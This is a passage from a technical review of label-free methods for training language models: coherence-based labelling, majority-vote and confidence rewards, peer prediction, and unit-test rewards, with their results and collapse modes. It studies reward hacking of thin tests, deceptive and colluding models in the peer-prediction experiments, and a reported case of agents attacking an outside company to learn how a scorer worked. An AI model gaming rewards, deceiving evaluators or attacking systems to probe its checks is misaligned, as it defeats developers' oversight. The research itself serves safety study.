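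The developers then finetune the pretrained model on the labels it found. If the examples are comparisons between two answers, this produces a reward model trained without anyone's preferences.

### Accuracy on four tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to check solutions to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), judge claims related to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each source of labels or, for CCS, the accuracy of the best probe.

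| Task | ICM | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | not tested |

ICM nearly matched correct labels on three tasks and beat human labels on Alpaca. However, the right answer in the Alpaca test was the majority view of four people, while each training label came from one person. The result therefore shows that ICM predicted the majority view better than training on individual opinions did, not that its judgements were better than the majority's.

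The gender task is stronger evidence that the method can go beyond human judgement. The right answer is a fact about the author, and five people hired to guess it were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues chose the task because pretrained models are much better at it than people.

ICM's labels also worked better than correct labels with the same number of random errors added. Wen and colleagues think this is because ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. This fit helps on a test of accuracy, but it also suggests that ICM's errors are systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors.

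### An assistant trained without preference labels

To test ICM in realistic training, Wen and colleagues used the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They gave it 5,000 pairs of responses to label, each with a claim that one response was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. These texts were too long to fit into one prompt, so the team used a variant of ICM that finetunes the model on some of the labels, has it relabel the rest, and repeats. They trained one reward model on the resulting labels and another on production-quality human labels, then trained a policy against each for 250,000 episodes.

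The two policies scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. It also reached a given score on chat prompts about 2.5 times as quickly.

The scores came from a third reward model, which Anthropic had built from Claude 4 Opus for production use. Both policies may have learned to raise their scores in ways a careful person would have noticed, as policies did in the experiments with AI judges. The scorer and the unsupervised reward model were also both built from Anthropic models, so they may share some errors.

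On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs averaged 79%, less than one trained on the same number of human labels. Most of the reward models were close to chance on two difficult parts of the test, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so the human labels evidently contained information that the model could not produce itself. ICM's reward model did better when human labels were scarce, beating one trained on 512 of them by 6%.

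### Poems about the sun

ICM can elicit only salient concepts, those that the pretrained model already represents strongly enough to pick out with little or no labelling. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun. They counted the poem that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun and the user's preference for it can't be inferred from consistency alone.

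A few human labels would have revealed the preference. A developer could presumably also make it salient by stating it in the prompt. Both remedies are harder when people can't articulate a preference and it differs from what the model expects.

### Replications

Two later studies by largely the same team, including ICM co-author Fabien Roger, examined why the method works and when it might fail. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) compared ICM with much simpler methods on the original four datasets.

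Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Much of the gap apparently came from the models not understanding the task and its format. A second method used the model's predictions from one round as examples for the next and made contradictory predictions consistent. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap, and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for finetuned models.

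This confirms that the model's own labels can nearly match correct ones on these datasets, but it makes ICM's search look less important. It also suggests that the datasets are easy tests of elicitation.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the original results with the published code, although they checked their settings with Wen and colleagues. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to measure accuracy.

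They also found that the consistency check for TruthfulQA used the correct answers, because it required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their true labels matched. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to the question of which is the biggest European city that does not host a national government, so the check requires them to have the same label. A model that knows London is a capital can therefore reject all three. This makes the 90.9% figure unreliable. The problem does not affect Alpaca, where the check needs only the rule that two responses can't each be better than the other.

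With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. A larger set of correct labels probably teaches the model something new, which elicitation can't do. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size, partly because the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples.

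*Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a self-published article, gives a more favourable report. It combines ICM with a method for training the policy directly on comparisons, and claims that this combination outperforms training on human labels.

### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, where people often disagree about the right label, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowd workers, ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. This was better than asking the pretrained models or their chatbot versions for labels.

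The gains on a second benchmark depended on the kind of moral judgement. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on common-sense questions, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two situations was more pleasant.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias, using statements that members of some group have a certain right. The pretrained models made errors on 12.0% of the statements, the chatbots on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. The test suits the method, because the correct answer for a given right is the same for every group. If a model recognises the right for most groups, mutual predictability will correct the labels for the others. If most of the labels were wrong, it would presumably make the correct ones wrong too.

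Finally, they built a moral reward model. They used ICM to label 4,000 examples, trained a first reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest of a set of about 199,000, and trained a second reward model on the whole set. The second model's accuracy was between 71.3% and 75.4%, slightly below that of a reward model trained on human labels. Yet the policy trained against it won 71.7% of comparisons with the policy trained on human labels. Either accuracy was again a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy, or the comparison favoured the unsupervised policy.

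Norm Bank records its participants' moral opinions and is not meant to establish what is right. A high score on it therefore means that ICM predicts people's moral opinions well, including any that later generations will reject.

### Stress tests

The team's second study, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), used datasets on which unsupervised methods were more likely to fail. The team tested CCS, related probes and the method of reusing predictions as examples, a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. They did not test ICM itself or finetune any models.

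They first added distracting features to the mathematics problems. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, perhaps because these features are less salient than someone's agreement.

The next experiment used political statements that a fact-checking website had rated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. As in the banana experiment, a prominent feature influenced the labels more than the question in the prompt did, but political leaning is a feature that occurs in real data.

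In another test, the methods had to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. Nearly all the examples would be safe in real use, so the team included few or no malicious ones. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one; guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the examples were safe, no method that relied on those examples scored above 75%.

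The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but all the methods were about equally confident about both. A reward model with this flaw would give strong rewards on questions where it has no basis for a judgement.

Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also warn that developers may not notice when a method has found the wrong feature, because they would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

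### Truth and what a typical person would say

A reward model should favour answers that are good, not answers that a typical person would call good. Consistency can't distinguish the two, because a typical person's judgements are also consistent with each other. Someone who overrates confident answers will rarely say both that A is better than B and that B is better than A, and a model that has learned this bias can predict the person's next judgement from the others.

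Suppose a typical person judges 900 of 1,000 comparisons correctly, so the person's labels differ from the true labels on 100. Suppose also that neither set of labels contains a contradiction and that the model predicts the 900 shared labels equally well in both. If the model gives each of the other 100 labels a probability of 0.8 in the person's set and 0.6 in the true set, the person's set scores higher on mutual predictability by $100 \ln(0.8/0.6) \approx 29$, and ICM ranks it above the true set despite its 100 errors. If the two probabilities were swapped, ICM would rank the true set higher. A developer without correct labels can't tell which has happened.

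*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to trust coherence. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, an initial estimate of which patterns of behaviour are likely, and shows that maximising coherence amounts to choosing the pattern with the shortest description under that prior. The pretrained model is the best available prior because it comes closest to the process that generated its training data. But people wrote most of that data, so the pattern with the shortest description may reflect what people tend to believe, whether or not it is true.

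In the experiments, ICM guessed an author's gender far better than typical people did, so it does not always copy them. But the bloggers had stated their own gender, and pretraining text contains plenty of writing by people who do the same, so a model can learn the connection from facts instead of opinions. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions directly, but besides the leaked labels, informed people have already written down its correct answers. Neither task covers a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect simple unsupervised methods to extract superhuman knowledge from a powerful model, because consistent and salient human beliefs may be wrong.

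Wen and colleagues still suggest a role for people, who would write the principles an assistant should follow. ICM would then label which responses follow them better, and people would check whether the model interprets the principles as intended, using methods such as AI critiques. The informative cases are those where the model and the person disagree. The person may have missed something that the model's label reflects, or the label may rest on a different meaning of "helpful". Telling these apart requires someone who can judge the responses correctly.

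## Agreement and confidence as rewards

Internal Coherence Maximization fixes its labels before training. Other methods compute a reward from the policy's own outputs during reinforcement learning, with no labels and no separate reward model. They reward the policy when its answers agree with each other or when its confidence in them is high. The policy is therefore its own evaluator, and its only advantage in that role is extra computation, since it can answer a question many times and compare the results.

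### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without the answer key. The policy answers each question 64 times. A program takes the most common final answer as the label and gives a reward of 1 to responses that match it and 0 to the rest. After each update, the new policy's answers determine the new labels.

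The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this training on three tests: AIME 2024 (30 problems from a difficult American school competition), MATH-500 (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
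| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Performance improved a great deal in mathematics but hardly at all in science. On another competition, the final accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters was more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote, so the model did more than learn to reproduce its initial majority answers. The same model gained 45 points on the easiest problems in MATH-500 but only 17 on the hardest.

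### Five votes between two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of the policy's samples is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. With five samples, the majority is right if at least three are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68.$$

If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

| Each sample is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 65 is right | Average reward with 5 samples |
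|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 95% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 32% | 5% | 0.70 |

The average reward is the same in both rows because it depends only on how much the samples agree. A developer could not tell from the reward alone whether training was reinforcing correct or incorrect answers.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority vote, which correspond to an evaluator's random and systematic mistakes. If the policy answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the majority is wrong only by chance, but if it is correct 40% of the time and its most common answer is wrong, more samples don't help.

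Training then makes the majority answer more likely, whether or not it is correct. In the exact solution of the training objective, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a wrong answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the majority answer's share approaches 100% as long as the same answer stays in the majority and each update raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar proof.

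He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only raised the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

### Wrong labels with mostly correct rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which served as the label, was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A weak model's wrong answers vary widely, so most of them differ from the label even when the label is wrong, and they correctly receive a reward of zero.

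They offer this as a reason why the method works on hard problems, but it explains less than it seems to. Suppose that out of 16 responses, three share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other twelve each give a different wrong answer. The vote correctly gives zero to the twelve, so 75% of the rewards are correct. But it rewards the three responses that share a wrong answer and gives zero to the right one, so training on this problem pushes the policy towards the shared mistake.

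An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that some of the improvement has little to do with correct labels. They chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and used those answers as training labels. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and another competition. They think that becoming more decisive on some problems carries over to others, where the model's preferred answer is right. They also cite other researchers' explanation that early gains come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

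### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards avoid this requirement by using the probabilities the policy gives to each possible next token. The policy writes several responses to a question, and those it wrote with more certainty receive higher rewards.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, rewards "self-certainty", the average distance of the policy's predictions from a uniform distribution $U$ over all tokens. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues, and separately Shivam Agarwal and colleagues, rewarded low entropy, a measure of how spread out the predictions are. For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the two rewards are

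$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

If the policy had only two possible tokens and gave them probabilities of 90% and 10%, that step would contribute 0.51 to the self-certainty reward and −0.33 to the entropy reward. An even split would contribute 0 and −0.69. Both contributions are the same whether the policy gives 90% to the right token or the wrong one.

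Zhao and colleagues report that their method matched training on correct answers in mathematics and sometimes outperformed it on other tasks, such as writing code. The two groups that used entropy also reported better reasoning. Agarwal's group also tried a version that rewards the average log-probability of the tokens the policy actually wrote.

### Questions the model writes for itself

These methods still need questions. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) has the model write them. One copy, the proposer, receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes a question. Another, the solver, answers it four times and earns reward for answers that match the majority. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, which steers it away from questions that are too easy or too hard. For programming, the proposer also writes five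 tests, and the solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes.

Chen and colleagues compared this with a reward for correct formatting alone. The table shows the percentage of test problems that 3-billion-parameter models solved.

| Task | Before training | Formatting reward | Self-questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
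| Programming | 32.0 | not tested | 39.1 |

Formatting alone produced about 70% of the gain on linear equations but less than a quarter of the gain on multiplication, so the model did learn some arithmetic. The figures are the best test accuracy within 100 training steps, so they could not show a later decline.

In one published example, the solver was asked for $384 \div (52 \times 2) + 7^3 - 111$. It rounded the division down to 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.7. If most of its samples did the same, the vote would reward the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues warn that nothing in the method can correct such a consistent mistake.

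### From agreement to the same answer every time

Under majority voting, a policy can earn full reward by ending every response with the same number, regardless of the question. Learning to do that can be easier than learning to solve hard problems.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and rewarded answers that matched the majority vote of 32 samples. At first, accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as with correct labels and roughly doubled. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward suddenly jumped. By then the policy was writing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer whatever the question. On an easier set of problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data.

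He and colleagues then compared five rewards on DAPO, using a smaller Qwen model and tuning the settings for each. With all five, accuracy rose and later fell. It fell most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, but even in the most stable run, which used majority voting, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The other rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas. Multiplying token probabilities favours short responses. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token response has a joint probability of 35% and a hundred-token response has 0.003%. The policy trained on this reward wrote shorter and shorter answers. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the advantage of short responses. But repeated text is easy to predict and improves the average, so policies trained on these rewards filled their responses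 with repetition.

Majority-vote rewards may do narrower damage than confidence or entropy rewards. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), policies that collapsed when trained on mathematics with majority-vote rewards had mostly learned to insert a fixed answer at the end, and they did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge. Policies that collapsed under confidence or entropy rewards got worse on those other tasks too.

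Collapse also depends on the number of training questions. In He and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on 128 or fewer problems did not collapse within 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more did. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the policy soon gives a unanimous answer to each question, so all its samples earn the same reward and training has nothing left to reinforce. On a large set, they suggest, new questions keep pushing the policy toward agreement until it finds one answer it can give to all of them. Small question sets may also explain why Zuo and colleagues, whose tests had between 30 and 500 questions, saw lasting gains.

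### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they found by testing the policy on 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers. Accuracy on other tests peaked at about the same step.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels throughout. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, so updating the votes had brought little benefit.
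- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data and brought accuracy close to that of training on the full set with correct labels. It worked even when they chose the problems by how strongly the original model agreed with itself, which requires no answers.

Freezing the votes prevents the policy from changing its evaluator, but the evaluator's original mistakes remain. The majority is usually right on the easiest problems, but those are also the problems where a developer least needs a new source of judgement.

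Other methods change the reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and labels some answers as wrong. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between responses at several levels of certainty. EVOL-RL, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, adds a reward for novel reasoning so that responses don't all converge. These changes may slow a collapse, but the reward still comes from the policy's own outputs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks the votes with outside tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

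He et al. found that, across seven models, those that took more steps to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. They present the number of steps before collapse as an efficient, label-free test of which model to train. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, and measuring that requires labels.

### Peer prediction

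Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict what other models will answer, even if those models disagree with it. Economists developed it to get people to report honestly when nobody can check their reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely participant $t$ was to give its answer $A_t$, first without help and then after reading the answer $A_s$ of participant $s$. The score of $s$ is the improvement,

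$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t),$$

averaged over the other participants and, if there are several, the experts. The expert can be much weaker than the participants, because it has to predict their answers and not judge whether they are right. This also works for long written arguments, where a vote would not.

Two participants answer a yes-or-no question for which both answers are equally likely in advance. Each has the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the other. Their honest answers agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If the other participant is honest and the expert knows these probabilities, the expected scores are as follows.

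| What the participant reports | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Its own answer | 0.07 |
| Nothing informative | 0 |
| The opposite of its own answer | −0.21 |

More generally, given what a participant believes, the prediction with the highest expected log score uses the participant's real answer. A false answer leads the expert to a worse prediction, which lowers the participant's own score. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by being the only one to change. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem also states that no other equilibrium gives a higher score.

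But another strategy may score as well as honest reporting. If both participants in the example reverse their answers, they still agree 68% of the time and score 0.07. The argument also concerns honesty, not truth, so a participant that honestly reports a misconception will score well if the others share it.

The theorem assumes that the participants and experts share the same initial beliefs about which answers are likely. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large groups whose beliefs vary within limits and come from the same population. Neither theorem covers participants that collude.

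### Training and testing with a weak expert

Qiu and colleagues first finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore it without using correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. An expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the team trained the finetuned model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, more than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's verdicts did.

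The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model, so peer prediction apparently restored the damaged model's use of knowledge it already had, without adding any. The team also trained on a fixed set of 120,000 pairs, so the policy could not search for answers that exploit the expert, the way policies do in longer reinforcement learning.

They then tested how well the scores separate honest from deceptive answers. Peer prediction worked best with experts much weaker than the participants, even when the participants were over 100 times larger. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out the likely answers by itself, while a weak one depends on what it reads, so a misleading answer lowers its author's score more. Small experts also detected the model from Wen and colleagues'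 reading experiment, which RLHF had taught to mislead people.

The results varied unevenly with the size of the expert. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher 80% of the time with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert.

Predicting correctness was harder than detecting deception. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were right.

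| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are usually low, and that averages over whole subjects correlate much better, at 0.80 in mathematics. But the correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers.

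Collusion is a problem in practice as well. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

### What has to be true of the model beforehand

None of these methods needs an evaluator stronger than the policy, but each relies on the models having a particular property before training starts.

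| Method | What it assumes | What training reinforces otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer is usually right | Its most common mistake |
| Confidence or entropy | Responses written with more certainty are more often right | Confident errors, very short answers or repetition |
| Self-questioning | The model also writes sensible questions and, for code, correct tests | Errors on questions of its own making |
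| Peer prediction | The participants' answers are related because they reflect the truth | Shared misconceptions or coordinated lies |

Majority voting has the most specific requirement, which is that the right answer must be more common than any single wrong one. Peer prediction can reward a minority answer if it helps the expert predict the others. For example, someone who solves a tricky problem can sometimes also guess where most people will go wrong. However, peer prediction needs several models whose errors are not all alike, which is hard to achieve when developers train them on much the same text.

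## Rewards from checkable tasks and their transfer to uncheckable ones

A majority vote among a model's own answers can reinforce a mistake indefinitely because nothing outside the model corrects it. A verifiable reward adds outside information through a fixed check, such as a unit test, a known answer or a proof checker. Much of the training behind reasoning models since 2025 has used such rewards. They don't require an evaluator stronger than the policy, because a program's tests give the same result whether or not the people training the model could have written the program.

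### One training step with unit tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs. The training used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for verifiable rewards. For each task, a training step goes as follows:

1. The policy reads the task and writes eight programs.
2. A computer runs the task's tests on each program. A program that passes them all earns 1, and any other earns 0.
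3. The algorithm compares each program's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in programs with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for the rest.

If two of the eight programs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing program gets 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one passes, it gets 2.65, so a rare success has more influence. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and the policy learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the policy sometimes solves.

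The algorithm also limits how far one step can move the policy. With the settings Liu and colleagues used, a step gains nothing from raising a token's probability by more than 30% or lowering it by more than 20%.

Nobody reads the programs during this process. Human judgement came in earlier, when someone wrote the tests.

### Where such checks exist

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good check. It must track the truth, take far less effort than producing an answer, and stay reliable when a policy trains against it. According to the paper, such checks exist only in formal domains, and its examples are proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also lists tasks with well-defined targets, such as mathematics problems with known answers, reading text in images and counting objects.

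An answer key exists only if someone has solved the problem or constructed it from a known answer, so open problems don't have one. A proof checker can help with open problems because it can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement even if no person could have found the proof. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Comparing an answer with the key can also take judgement, since a program has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5, or two forms of a long formula, are the same. *RLPR* (2025) notes that checkers built from fixed rules struggle with unusual cases, and instead rewards the policy according to the probability it gives to the reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tests one rule-based checker and 13 language models, and recommends a general-purpose language model for comparing complicated answers. That puts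 a learned judge back into training, but the judge only has to recognise equivalent answers, not solve the problem.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that companies have used to evaluate their models. Each problem comes from a bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code without seeing the tests, and it solves the problem if the new code passes all of them. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

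In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 of them (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three faults.

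The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. Even so, the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full set of 500. A model that solved all but the flawed problems would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included it because the model had learned it from the project's release notes. If developers used such tests as a reward, they would reinforce knowledge of the original solution and penalise correct programs that differ from it.

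### Tests that accept wrong programs

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have the same faults as tasks in the earlier benchmark, but others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all public tasks, compared with 4.1% in an automated review.

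A test that checks too little is the more dangerous fault in a reward because it rewards wrong work. Zhang cites a 2026 audit by Rajan of two public collections of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

Running a program reliably shows what it does on a given input, but tests cover only the inputs somebody chose, so a wrong program can pass them all. Random errors in a check average out, as they do in human labels, but a wrong program that passes every time gets the same reward as a correct one, however long training lasts. Zhang cites experiments in which training tolerated random errors in up to 15% of verdicts, and others in which systematic errors made training collapse.

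To measure the effect of naturally thin tests, Zhang trained the same models on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests (about three per task) or a stricter set (about 105 per task). After 400 steps, the average success rates on new tasks differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The thin tests had inflated the training reward by 8.4 points without a measurable loss of skill.

The stricter tests also contained mistakes, so Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that passed the thin tests and failed the strict ones. About 48% were actually wrong. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of rewards going to these programs did not grow during training, so the models had apparently not learned to exploit the tests. The models were small and training was short, so this is weak evidence about a large model that trains for much longer.

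Developers can find many of the thin tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the thin tests but failed the strict ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. However, this method requires someone to build the strict tests first.

More capable systems may look for weaknesses in the check itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company during a test, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

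### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers could train a model on tasks they can check and hope that what it learns carries over to tasks they can't. In one version of this idea, easy-to-hard generalization, people label only problems they can judge reliably, and the model then has to handle harder ones. The labels are correct but don't cover the harder problems. Weak-to-strong training uses labels that do cover them, but some of those labels are wrong.

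Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with models that answer questions. They trained or prompted Llama-2-70B with easy or hard examples, tested it on hard questions, and calculated

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}},$$

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or none. If a model scores 50% without examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, it has recovered 80% of the gap.

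The model usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. On college-level science and mathematics, it recovered 57% even when the easy examples were third-grade science questions, and 74% when they were eighth-grade questions. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples elicited knowledge the model already had, but they could not rule out that it had seen the test questions in pretraining.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Their mathematics problems had five difficulty levels. They trained reward models to judge each step of a solution on levels 1 to 3, then used these models to score solutions at levels 4 and 5, where the training had included no solutions or answers. If judging is easier than solving, the reward model might stay reliable on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

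Reward models worked well for choosing among finished answers. Weighting votes by the reward model's scores gave better results than a plain majority vote, especially on harder problems. In programming, a 34-billion-parameter policy trained on introductory problems solved 18 of 300 harder interview problems with a single attempt each. Using a reward model trained on the same introductory problems to pick the best of 16 attempts raised the number solved to 32.

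Training a policy against the reward model gave weaker evidence. The table shows how many test problems a 7-billion-parameter policy solved, calculated from the published percentages. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and iterative DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons between its own answers.

| Training | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) |
|---|---|---|
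| Imitation of easy solutions | 105 | 39 |
| PPO on easy problems, known answers only | 121 | 40 |
| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 128 | 42 |
| Iterative DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 128 | 42 |
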